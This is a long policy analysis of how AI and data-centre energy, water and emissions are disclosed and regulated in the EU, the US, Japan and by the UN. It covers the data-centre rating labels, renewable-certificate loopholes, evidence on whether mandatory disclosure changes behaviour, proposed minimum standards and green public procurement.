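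Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption does little harm for inference, because outsiders can run an open model and measure the energy it uses. But they cannot repeat the training to measure its energy use, and few developers publish the footprint of training voluntarily. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so an abandoned experiment can use a great deal of electricity without being documented.

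The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents and fine a company solely for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", so a company that leaves out an energy figure is more likely to face informal talks than a fine.

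### Data centres: what operators report

Data-centre operators report under a separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive. The duty applies to sites whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW, of which there are roughly 770, according to Mereu. The law firm DLA Piper says operators send figures for each site to an EU database, either directly or through a national scheme. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025, and they are now due every May. About half of the operators reported this year.

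*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centre operators to report their power usage effectiveness (PUE), their water use, the share of waste heat they reuse and the share of their energy that counts as renewable. They do not separate AI from other computing, so even a complete database would not show how much electricity AI uses.

The European Commission adopted the next stage, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September 2026. The scheme turns the reported figures into a label with grades from A to G. According to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters, the database will generate the labels automatically, and the first are due by 15 August 2027. Each label is public and lasts a year. Data centres used for defence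 and civil protection are exempt, while smaller sites and sites under construction can take part voluntarily.

The scheme probably gives a letter from A to G to only two measures, PUE and water use, and shows the others beside them. Linklaters describes it this way, and CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* also says that the adopted scheme grades energy and water efficiency. Mereu instead describes a single grade that combines energy, water, waste heat, clean energy and flexibility towards the grid.

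The PUE limits come from the March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). Linklaters reports that the July draft kept them.

| Grade | PUE | Overhead for every 100 kWh of computing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 15 kWh |
| B | 1.15 to 1.25 | 15 to 25 kWh |
| C | 1.25 to 1.35 | 25 to 35 kWh |
| D | 1.35 to 1.5 | 35 to 50 kWh |
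| E | 1.5 to 1.7 | 50 to 70 kWh |
| F | 1.7 to 1.9 | 70 to 90 kWh |
| G | Over 1.9 | Over 90 kWh |

A data centre with a PUE of 1.4, roughly the average that the IEA's figures imply, would get a D. The new centre that Epoch AI modelled, with a PUE of 1.14, would get an A. For water, a site gets an A if it takes in no more than 0.1 litres per kWh of computing and a G if it takes in more than one litre.

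The July draft lets operators deduct the energy they use to raise waste heat to a temperature that a heating network can use, which removes a penalty for reusing heat. It also requires them to count all fresh water, including water from rivers and wells, whereas the March draft counted only drinking water.

Neither letter grade measures whether the computers do useful work. A site full of idle servers can earn an A. An operator whose tenants switch to more efficient models may get a worse grade, just as it may miss a PUE target on a loan. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the March draft for ignoring the efficiency of computing equipment. Linklaters reports that the Commission will consider adding such a measure when it reviews the scheme.

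### The objection about renewable certificates

Mereu, citing the Brussels news site EUobserver, warns that a site powered by coal or gas could get a high rating by buying renewable certificates to cover its annual consumption. If only PUE and water get letter grades, certificates cannot change the rating. But the grades are then even less informative about emissions than Mereu suggests, because a gas-powered site with efficient cooling would get an A for energy without buying any certificates.

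Certificates do affect the renewable share, which appears on the same label. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 10 MW, or 240 MWh a day, and buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 MW for eight hours a day. The daily totals match, so the data centre can report that 100% of its power is renewable. But the solar farm covers the site's demand for only those eight hours, which is 80 MWh, a third of the total. If the other 160 MWh comes from a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, the site still causes 64 tonnes of emissions a day.

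The March draft would have closed most of this gap. Argus Media's *EU draft sets granular GOO rules for data centres* (2026) reports that operators could have counted a certificate only if the electricity came from the same 15-minute period as their own use and from the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale price. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the power plant could be no more than ten years old, with a temporary exception for existing long-term contracts.

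Finnish Energy (2026), the industry's association in Finland, objected that national registries could not yet process 15-minute certificates without major investment. It also argued that the rule would raise prices by splitting one European market into thousands of small ones. The objection about registries was weak, because the draft applied the rule only in countries where such certificates were available. The objection about prices is better founded, because a certificate for a windless winter evening would be scarce and expensive. However, that high price would also reward companies for supplying clean power when it is short.

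The industry got most of what it wanted in the July draft. Linklaters reports that the main renewable figure now counts certificates from any connected bidding zone, even if the power was not generated when the site used it. A second figure on the label counts only certificates from new plants that generate power at the time the site uses it. Someone who understands the difference could spot a site that relies on unmatched certificates from old plants, but few customers are likely to understand it.

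According to Mereu, the Commission responds that the scheme is a step towards greater transparency and that it will review how well the scheme works by the end of 2028. The objection will therefore remain unresolved for the first year of labels and probably longer.

The renewable share that data centres report already does little to distinguish between sites. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* cites a Commission study in which the reported share averaged 87% across the EU. Renewables supply only about half of the EU's electricity, so much of that 87% must come from certificates and supply contracts rather than the local grid mix.

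National law can have the same weakness. German data centres must already get half of their energy from renewable sources, and all of it from 2027, but only "on balance". According to Kayser-Bril in *The murky mechanics of data centers’ green electricity*, a site could therefore run entirely on fossil gas and still count as green. The German government is reviewing the law.

By June, a separate dispute over nuclear power had delayed the label, Stan reported. The July draft introduced a "low-emission" figure that includes nuclear power, and the label will show it separately from the renewable figure.

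### The objection about climate and location

Technology companies object to the scheme for different reasons. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, that the scheme should not apply the same criteria to data centres in Finland and southern Spain. Cooling takes less energy where the outside air is cold, so a site in Finland will have a lower PUE than an equally well-run site in southern Spain.

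The Commission will publish a document that puts each site's PUE in the context of the local weather, but it will not adjust the grade. Whether it should depends on the label's purpose, because an adjusted grade would measure the operator's skill more fairly, while an unadjusted one better shows how much electricity goes on overhead such as cooling. The Commission says the scheme is meant to make it easier to compare data centres in the same region, where the weather hardly differs, but investors will probably also use the grades to choose between countries.

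CCIA Europe also argues that the water grade will push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity. The trade-off is real, because evaporating water removes heat efficiently. If an operator stopped using evaporation, cutting its water use from 1.1 to 0.1 litres per kWh but raising its PUE from 1.15 to 1.3, its water grade would improve from G to A and its energy grade would fall from A to C. An operator in a rainy region might choose differently from one in a dry region, and separate grades at least let readers see the choice.

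### What the public still cannot see

The label shows ratios and grades but not total consumption. A 500 kW data centre and a 500 MW data centre would both get an A for energy if each had a PUE of 1.15, although at full load the first would use about 5 GWh a year and the second about 5 TWh. Total consumption matters more than the grade to neighbours worried about the grid or the water supply.

The Commission holds the figures for each site, but its public dashboard shows only aggregated data. Journalists and campaigners blame a confidentiality clause in the reporting rules. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* traces the clause to lobbying by technology companies. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data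 centre environmental footprint*). The usual argument for confidentiality is that energy use reveals a company's computing capacity to its competitors. This concern is reasonable for a company with a single site, but it is harder to see why it would justify keeping water use confidential.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, has taken the matter to the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), the group accuses the Commission of breaching the treaty and says the scheme contains most of the exceptions that the industry lobbied for.

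Without the official figures, journalists produce their own estimates. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Revealed*, published energy, water and emissions estimates for thousands of European projects on 3 December and found that the plans could raise electricity use tenfold. Developers often announce more data centres than they build, so the tenfold increase is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

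### Whether the rating scheme has become law

The Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, had two months from September to object to the scheme. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign against the confidentiality clause, gave 9 November as the deadline for a group of MEPs to object. It called the environmental impact of data centres "completely secret" under the new law, which is an overstatement because the labels will be public.

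The scheme has probably survived, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list it among the main votes of the Parliament's late-November session. But the Parliament or the Council can usually extend such a period by two months, which would move the deadline into January 2027.

### Companies: EU and American reporting rules

Company-wide reporting covers AI only as part of a total. The usual accounting rules sort a company's emissions into Scope 1, from fuel the company burns, Scope 2, from electricity it buys, and Scope 3, from everything else in its supply chain and the use of its products. A provider that runs its own data centres reports their electricity under Scope 2, while a company that rents a model reports its share of the emissions under Scope 3.

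The CSRD, the EU directive that covered seven of the Dutch interviewees' employers, requires companies to publish all three in reports checked by auditors if climate change is a material issue for them. Under its standards, they must give Scope 2 emissions by both the location-based and market-based methods, so readers can see how much of a reduction comes from certificates.

The EU has since excluded most companies from the directive. It originally applied to large companies, including many with only 250 employees, and the Commission expected it to cover about 50,000. In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. In February 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. It also made reporting standards for particular industries voluntary. A compulsory standard for technology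 companies could have required them to report on AI separately.

The changes also let suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse requests from reporting companies for information beyond a short voluntary standard. An insurer that buys AI from a small vendor may therefore have to rely on estimates based on its own spending. The largest providers are too big to use this exception, but the directive does not require them to give customers a figure for each model either.

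California's SB 253 may reveal more about AI companies than any other current law. It applies to private and listed companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The state's Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first reports, which cover Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It said it would not punish incomplete figures in the first year from companies that made a good-faith effort. Scope 3 reporting starts in 2027.

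Scope 3 matters most for AI developers that rent their computing. If a cloud company owns and runs the chips, emissions from the electricity they use generally fall under the developer's Scope 3. The first reports leave out Scope 3, so a large AI developer's reported emissions could resemble those of an ordinary office business. Even when Scope 3 is added in 2027, the figures will cover the whole company, without separating training from inference or one model from another. The maximum penalty of $500,000 a year is 0.05% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and companies cannot be penalised for errors in Scope 3 figures that they disclosed in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

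A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to report how climate change threatens their finances. A federal appeals court suspended the law in November 2025 while considering a challenge from business groups. At the federal level, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule for listed companies in 2024, put it on hold when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025.

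### American proposals and Japanese rules

Members of Congress have proposed disclosure rules specific to AI, but none has become law. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's footprint and set up a voluntary reporting system. It lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Clean Cloud Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would go further by having federal agencies collect electricity data each year from data centres with more than 100 kW of computing equipment, a fifth of the EU's threshold, and charge fees to those with the dirtiest power.

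States have adopted narrower duties. Texas's SB 6 requires customers seeking a grid connection of 75 MW or more to tell the utility whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state and what backup generators they have. These disclosures help grid planners avoid building for the same project twice, but they go to the utility and the grid operator, not the public. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have made data centres report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

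Japan covers data centres under its older Energy Conservation Act, which requires any company that uses energy equivalent to 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year, very roughly 6 GWh of electricity, to report to the government annually. Since 2022 the economy ministry has also set data-centre operators a benchmark PUE of 1.4, and it publishes the names of companies that meet its benchmarks. The threshold applies to the whole company, so an operator whose small sites together exceed it has to report in Japan, but would not have to in the EU if each site stayed below 500 kW.

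### The UN's voluntary initiative

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June 2026. He asked AI companies to measure and disclose their carbon pollution and the water and land their operations use (St. John, 2026). He also asked them to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. According to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), the idea came from a report by the university's water institute, and the initiative aims to make companies' footprints public and comparable.

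*UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the initiative is voluntary and that the UN did not present it to the industry beforehand. The initiative is still broader than any of the laws, since it covers AI companies' land and water use as well as carbon, and calls for the results to be made public.

Companies would need common rules on what to count before their figures could be compared, and Google and Mistral had none when they published theirs. The renewable pledge would also need rules. If companies can meet it with annual certificates, the data centre with the distant solar farm already complies, even though two-thirds of its electricity comes from other power plants on the grid.

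## Does compulsory disclosure change what companies do?

Mandatory disclosure has cut emissions in other industries, usually by less than 10%. The cuts came mostly where the figures were public and companies could compare themselves with similar ones. The disclosure rules that apply to AI rarely meet those conditions, and many data centres do not comply with the rules.

### Who would have to use the figures

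Managers may notice waste while collecting data for disclosure. Noticing it leads to cuts only if the figures relate to something managers can change and the saving is worth the effort. An AI team can learn very little from a building's yearly energy total about which of its jobs to cut.

Buyers may choose a cleaner supplier if they can compare suppliers on a common scale. *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (Hinterholzer, Hintemann and colleagues, 2025) studied options for the EU's data-centre label, which Hinterholzer expects to help customers find centres that meet their requirements. The label could help a company that rents space in a data centre, but it does little for an insurer that buys access to a model for its chatbot and may not know which data centre the model runs in.

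For disclosure to change what companies do, investors and the public need to see the figures and have some power over the company. Linklaters expects the label to affect operators' access to green finance, which would give it some influence over them. Neighbours care more about total water and electricity use, which the label leaves out.

Regulators can use the data to set limits without publishing it, but they need complete and accurate reports from the whole industry, including its worst sites.

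### How many data centres report

The EU's reporting duty for data centres has run for three rounds. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, found that 770 data centres reported in the first round, about 35% of the estimated total. No data centres reported from six member states, and fewer than three reported from each of five others. In Ireland, where data centres use over a fifth of metered electricity, about one in six took part, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. The foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report.

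The 35% is a rough figure because the researchers took the number of existing centres mainly from a commercial directory, which relies largely on operators to submit their own entries. The 770 also included some smaller sites that have to report only under national law.

Worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting, in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). For the third, Mereu cites an anonymous Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so, a remark first reported in Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026).

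The figure of 770 centres obliged to report is probably a mistake, because 770 is also the number that reported in the first round. The International Institute of Refrigeration puts the number of eligible centres at over 2,000. If about 385 of some 2,200 eligible centres reported in 2026, the compliance rate is under a fifth. If only 770 centres are obliged to report, the rate is half, and the earlier estimate of the total was far too high. In either case, many operators are not complying with the law.

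There is a similar gap in the Netherlands. The government agency that collects the data lists 104 centres, while the industry association counts 186 commercial ones above the EU threshold (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret*). Only 44 of those 186 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026), which calls the Netherlands one of Europe's more transparent countries. Journalists used freedom of information laws to ask all 27 member states for the reported data, and Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) says they met "a wall of silence".

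Operators in the United States are no more forthcoming. Martinez (2026) reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that less than a third of companies replied when a Texas state agency surveyed them about their data centres' water use.

Some of the figures that operators report are wrong. In the EU's first reporting round, the average data centre reported 17,075 kW of computing capacity and 15.5 GWh of computing energy a year, which would mean that its machines ran at about 10% of capacity. The median figures imply about 48%. A few operators probably entered their data in the wrong units, and the Commission's assessment suggests the same explanation for similar oddities.

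Even these incomplete data were useful to officials, because they cast doubt on large providers' description of small data centres as hugely wasteful, with a PUE well above 2 or 3. The average reported PUE of the smallest and largest groups differed by only about 40%, and larger centres tended to use more water for each unit of computing. The comparison may make small centres look better than they are if the worst of them did not report.

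### What older disclosure duties achieved

AI disclosure rules are too new to evaluate, so the best evidence comes from older disclosure rules in other industries. Economists usually compare companies or sites that a rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after the rule begins. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

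Since 2013, the UK has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, compared these companies with others in Europe. The companies required to report cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

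The emissions data came from industrial sites that already had to measure and pay for their emissions under the EU's emissions trading system. Managers therefore learned little new from disclosure, and pressure from investors or the public is a more likely cause of the cuts. The data would not include emissions that a company moved to a site outside the system.

The American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each site's emissions. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), Sorabh Tomar found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after the agency released the data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. Tomar concludes that companies used the data to compare their sites with those of their peers, and that concern about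 future legislation gave them a reason to improve.

Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang studied power plants in the same programme for *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021). Plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%, with larger cuts at plants owned by listed companies. But companies that also owned plants too small to report shifted some of their emissions to those plants, so the published figures overstated the benefit to the climate.

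In *Different rays of sunlight* (2013), Daniel Matisoff found that neither earlier mandatory carbon reporting in some American states nor a voluntary scheme backed by investors changed plants' emissions, emissions intensity or output. He suggests that how the information reaches its audience matters.

Many American cities have benchmarking laws, which require owners of large buildings to report their energy use each year, often for publication. In *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?*, Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls (2015) compared office buildings in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle with offices elsewhere and found that the laws reduced utility spending by about 3%.

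*Estimating energy savings from benchmarking policies in New York City* (Meng, Hsu and Han, 2017), which covered New York alone, found larger savings of 6% after three years and 14% after four. New York also brought in compulsory energy audits for large buildings in this period, so publication may not explain all of the savings. The two studies also measured different things, since a building's utility bill depends on prices as well as energy use.

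### Would the same happen with AI?

An 8% cut would be worth having, as it would save about 41 TWh of the roughly 510 TWh that AI data centres may use in 2030. But their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and growth at that pace would cancel an 8% cut in less than three months. The older studies measured mature industries, where a cut of that size lowers total emissions for years.

Energy costs also matter less to people who make decisions about AI than to power plant managers. Fuel is usually the largest running cost of a fossil-fuelled power plant, so a manager who finds waste in the reported figures can save a lot of money. By contrast, electricity is only about 4% of the price of renting an AI chip. The largest data centre operators have huge electricity bills, but they already measure their energy use closely and would learn little from having to report it.

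Tomar's result is a bad sign for the EU AI Act in particular. The Act requires developers to document their models' energy use but to show it only to regulators who ask, which resembles the stage of the American programme that produced no cuts. If these figures are confidential, developers cannot compare their models with those of competitors.

The EU's data-centre labels are more promising because they will be public. They help companies compare buildings, but most of the choices that determine AI's energy use concern models. A centre that improved its PUE from 1.4 to 1.15 would rise from a D to an A and use 18% less electricity for the same computing. New centres built for AI often start near 1.15, so they have little room to improve.

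AI companies could also shift emissions more easily than electricity companies. An electricity company can move output only between plants on connected grids, while an AI provider can train a model on another continent. The provider can also buy renewable certificates, or rent chips instead of owning them, which moves the emissions from their electricity out of the category that California already requires it to report and into one it must report only from 2027.

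Disclosure for each data centre is therefore likely to produce modest savings in cooling and other overhead, mostly at older centres. A public energy figure for each model, measured on the same tasks, would be closer to the conditions under which American plants cut their emissions. It might have more effect than disclosure had in those industries, because a developer that made a wasteful model more efficient could save on chips as well as electricity.

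### From labels to limits

Anyone can ignore a label, so the European Commission is considering minimum performance standards, which would legally require data centres to reach set levels of efficiency. In June 2026 it said the standards would cover both new and existing centres, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026).

Several of the thresholds that Mereu lists as under discussion are close to targets the industry set itself in the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact. The signatories of this voluntary agreement run about 90% of Europe's data-centre capacity, according to the Commission's assessment.

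| Measure | Thresholds under discussion | The industry's own pact |
|---|---|---|
| PUE, new centres | Below 1.3 by design and below 1.4 within three years of operation | 1.3 by 2025, or 1.4 in warmer climates |
| PUE, existing centres | Below 1.5 by 2030 | 1.3 by 2030 for larger centres, or 1.4 in warmer climates |
| Water per kWh of computing | At most 0.4 litres by 2030 | 0.4 litres by 2040 |
| Renewable supply | 100% by 2030 | 100% by the end of 2030, or carbon-free power matched by the hour |

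For existing centres, the PUE threshold is looser than both the industry's own pact and German law, which requires them to reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Only the water threshold is clearly stricter than the pact, because it applies ten years earlier.

A legal limit can achieve more than a pledge because it also binds operators that never signed. Lowering a centre's PUE from 1.8 to 1.5 would cut its electricity use by 17% for the same computing. But the limit would affect few centres if most already comply. Average figures from the EU's first reporting round imply a PUE of about 1.3, although the centres that did not report may be less efficient.

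The renewable threshold would probably have the least effect. Reporting centres already claim 87% renewable energy on average, and annual certificates backed about 70% of the renewable energy they claimed, according to the Green Web Foundation. If the standards accept such certificates, as Mereu warns they might, an operator can reach 100% by buying more of them.

### When the standards could apply

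The Commission opened a public consultation on minimum standards on 21 September 2026, which runs until 14 December, and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Mereu wrongly gives that quarter as the date when the standards become legally binding. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that the consultation only gathers evidence and that any compulsory standard would still have to go through the legislative process.

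Other dates also point to a later start. According to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, the supporting study began at the end of January 2026 and lasts about 24 months, so it will finish after the planned proposal. In November 2025, Uptime Institute expected the values to be final only in late 2027 or early 2028 (*EU label and performance value proposals move ahead*). The Irish Times reports that the EU's data-centre capacity should grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030. If it grows evenly, half of the new capacity will be running by mid-2028, perhaps before any limit applies.

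### The arguments over limits

The case for limits is strongest where disclosure has the least effect. A label works only if customers, lenders or neighbours care about it and can act on it, and there is little evidence that AI's customers do. A limit works without their interest, as long as it is enforced. It also removes the worst performers, whose customers may be the least interested in a label.

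In a statement carried by Euronext's *EU plans energy standards data centres amid concerns over soaring power use*, the Commission warned that without EU action now, the problems could grow and become harder to solve as the sector uses more energy. This argument for acting early is most persuasive for new buildings, because choosing an efficient cooling system at the design stage is much cheaper than replacing an inefficient one later.

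DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, calls performance standards for data centres premature and potentially harmful, and says they could distort the market. Its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) argues that water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse depend on one another, and asks for a phased approach based on evidence. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact also warned against rushing, according to Spencer Jones's *Data centre 'minimum performance standards' under spotlight in Europe* (2025).

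The objection about evidence has some merit. The Commission's study for the standards relies on the first two reporting rounds. Most centres may not have taken part in those rounds, and some sent implausible figures. If better-run centres were more likely to report, the data would make the industry look more efficient than it is, and officials would underestimate how much a limit could save.

But operators caused much of this problem by not reporting, and an industry should not be able to postpone regulation by withholding the data. DIGITALEUROPE is also poorly placed to complain about the lack of information. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, the Commission copied an amendment suggested by Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE when it wrote the clause that keeps each centre's figures from the public. The clause does not by itself explain the gaps in the data, because it does not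 limit what operators send to the Commission, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the figures.

The point about measures that depend on one another is sound, and it matters more for a limit than for a label. Like a loan tied to PUE, a PUE limit can penalise an operator whose tenants switch to more efficient models, and the operator could then be in breach of the law rather than just get a lower grade. The Commission could avoid this by testing the building's design rather than its yearly results, as the 1.3 threshold for new centres would do.

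Like the label, the thresholds leave out the efficiency of the computing itself. Officials could add a measure of how busy the servers are, but a busy server may be running a needlessly large model. Limiting the models themselves would require an agreed test of energy per task, and the EU has not proposed one.

The Commission is also under pressure to get data centres built quickly. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up their expansion. The draft contains no new binding green commitments, so minimum standards remain the EU's main way to impose them on the sector.

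## Can public procurement create demand for sustainable AI?

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies. It comes to around €2 trillion a year in the EU, or 14% of GDP, according to ECOS (2026), an environmental group that works on technical standards. AI's share of this total is unknown. In green public procurement, public bodies use environmental criteria to decide what to buy.

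Few private companies seem to make emissions a condition when they buy AI, but a government can instruct thousands of offices to do so. EU law already lets public buyers favour efficient AI, but hardly any rules require them to. Public buyers are probably too small a market to change how the largest providers build their models. They have a better chance of getting those providers to publish energy figures.

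### Ways to ask for efficiency

A tax office inviting bids to run a chatbot, for example, can set a minimum requirement, award points for efficiency or write a duty into the contract. The European Commission's *EU GPP criteria for data centres, server rooms and cloud services* (2020) provides wording for all three, in a basic "core" version and a stricter "comprehensive" one.

A minimum requirement excludes any bid that fails it. For example, a common type of two-processor server must score at least 13 on a standard efficiency test under the core criteria and at least 18 under the comprehensive criteria. A requirement that is too loose changes nothing, and one that is too strict may leave the buyer with no bids.

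An award criterion gives better bids more points. One of the Commission's criteria gives the most points to the bid whose servers would draw the least power, and scores the others in proportion. Another, for services that move scattered computing onto fewer machines, gives full points if the servers will be more than 70% busy on average, 80% of the points for 40–70%, and half for 25–40%. This second criterion rewards keeping servers busy, a kind of efficiency that the EU's A-to-G data-centre label leaves out.

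A contract clause applies after the buyer has chosen a supplier. It might require the supplier to report its computers' energy use every month, and the buyer can impose penalties if the service falls short of what the supplier promised in its bid.

Whatever the method, the criterion has to concern what the public body is buying. The tax office may ask how much energy its chatbot will use, but may not require bidders to have a climate policy for their whole business.

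### A scoring example

The tax office receives two bids. It scores each on price and on energy by dividing the lowest value by the bid's own value, then combines the two scores using weights it published in advance.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.00 million | €1.06 million |
| Energy over the contract | 700 MWh | 400 MWh |
| Price score | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Energy score | 0.571 | 1.000 |
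| Total with 5% of the weight on energy | **0.979** | 0.946 |
| Total with 15% of the weight on energy | 0.936 | **0.952** |

If *w* is the weight on energy, bid A's total score is 1 − 0.429*w* and bid B's is 0.943 + 0.057*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 12%. Below that weight, the energy criterion does not change which bid wins.

The higher weight leads the tax office to choose B, which costs €60,000 more and saves 300 MWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, that avoids 120 tonnes at €500 a tonne. On a grid that emits 0.05 kg, it avoids 15 tonnes at €4,000 a tonne. Most public bodies could cut emissions more cheaply elsewhere, for instance in their own buildings.

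EU law also allows life-cycle costing, in which the buyer adds running costs and the cost of emissions to the price. Suppose the tax office would run either system on its own premises, paying 8 cents per kWh for electricity and counting emissions at €100 a tonne. Bid A then costs €1.084 million and bid B €1.108 million, so A wins. The carbon price would have to exceed €300 a tonne for B to win. A 15% weight is therefore hard to justify by this contract's emissions alone. It makes more sense if the supplier builds a more efficient service to win the contract and then sells it to other customers.

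Energy points also matter only when the efficient bid costs more. Practices that save compute usually lower the price anyway, so the points are most useful for practices that cut only emissions, such as running the chatbot in a cleaner region. For those, the buyer should score emissions instead of megawatt-hours.

Scoring bids against the best one also allows a losing bid to change the winner. Suppose a third company offers to do the work with 100 MWh, for €1.5 million. With energy weighted at 15%, its bid comes last, with 0.717. But it lowers the energy scores of the other two so much that A now beats B, by 0.871 to 0.839. The tax office can avoid this by publishing a fixed scale, for example with full points at 400 MWh and none at 800 MWh.

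Relative scoring doesn't work when there is only one bidder, because that bid is automatically the best and gets full marks whatever it uses. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in 2023 that procedures with only one bidder had risen to over 40% of the total by 2021.

### Rules and guidance in 2026

| Rule or guidance | Status | Energy content |
|---|---|---|
| EU green procurement criteria for data centres and cloud services (2020) | Voluntary | Server efficiency, cooling, utilisation, renewable supply |
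| EU Energy Efficiency Directive, Article 7 | Binding; national laws due by October 2025 | Large contracts must favour energy-efficient products and services |
| EU model contract clauses for AI (2025) | Voluntary | None |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed in June 2026 | No energy criterion for public buyers |
| French guidance on frugal AI and ecodesign (2024) | Voluntary | Whether a service needs AI, and how to limit its computing |
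| UK carbon reduction plans | Compulsory for central government contracts above £5 million a year | Emissions of the whole company, not of the service |

The 2020 criteria were still voluntary in July 2026, when the European Commission listed them without any sign of a revision. They predate the AI boom and fit AI poorly. The points for low idle power exclude high-performance servers and servers with built-in accelerators, which AI mostly runs on, and no criterion covers the choice of model. The comprehensive version does, however, score renewable supply by how well its generation over time matches the data centre's demand. The Commission tried to bring a similar idea into the data-centre label in March 2026 but had mostly given it up by July.

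The Energy Efficiency Directive is the strongest of these rules. Its 2012 version applied only to central governments, but the 2023 version covers public bodies generally. *Directive 2023/1791 EED* (Buftic, 2023) describes this as a move from discretionary to compulsory green criteria. Governments had to put most of the 2023 version into national law by 11 October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU Energy Efficiency Directive 2023/1791*. Orrick's *German Energy Efficiency Act* (2026) explains that a draft amendment in Germany would update the purchasing requirements.

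The directive is weaker for AI than it appears, because a tax office can rent a chatbot and comply without asking about energy. Where EU green criteria exist, the directive requires buyers to make "best efforts" to meet the core technical specifications, and it lists data centres and cloud services among the examples. But the core specifications contain almost nothing for a body that buys a cloud service. The minimum server efficiency applies to equipment purchases, and the cooling requirement that covers cloud services belongs to the comprehensive level.

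The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contains no requirement on energy or emissions. Suppliers must document the "computational resources" they used to develop and train the system, which a buyer could use to make a rough estimate of the energy used. The audit clause is more useful because it lets the public body inspect the supplier's records and premises, interview its staff and publish the conclusions once a year. If a buyer added an energy limit to the clauses, it could use the same right to check compliance. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the latest update "really minor" and finds that it mostly tightens the references to the AI Act. The Act itself has no energy provisions for buyers, and this gap carries over into the contracts.

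The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would have been the obvious place to require public buyers to consider energy efficiency. The Commission acknowledges in the accompanying explanation that the Energy Efficiency Directive gives data-centre operators no incentive to improve beyond transparency and reputation. Article 32 would instead require public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to score bids on how far they strengthen European supply chains, for example by using chips designed or made in the EU. These points must be "ancillary and not decisive". Buyers could still add energy criteria, but these would compete with the compulsory points for whatever weight is left after price and quality.

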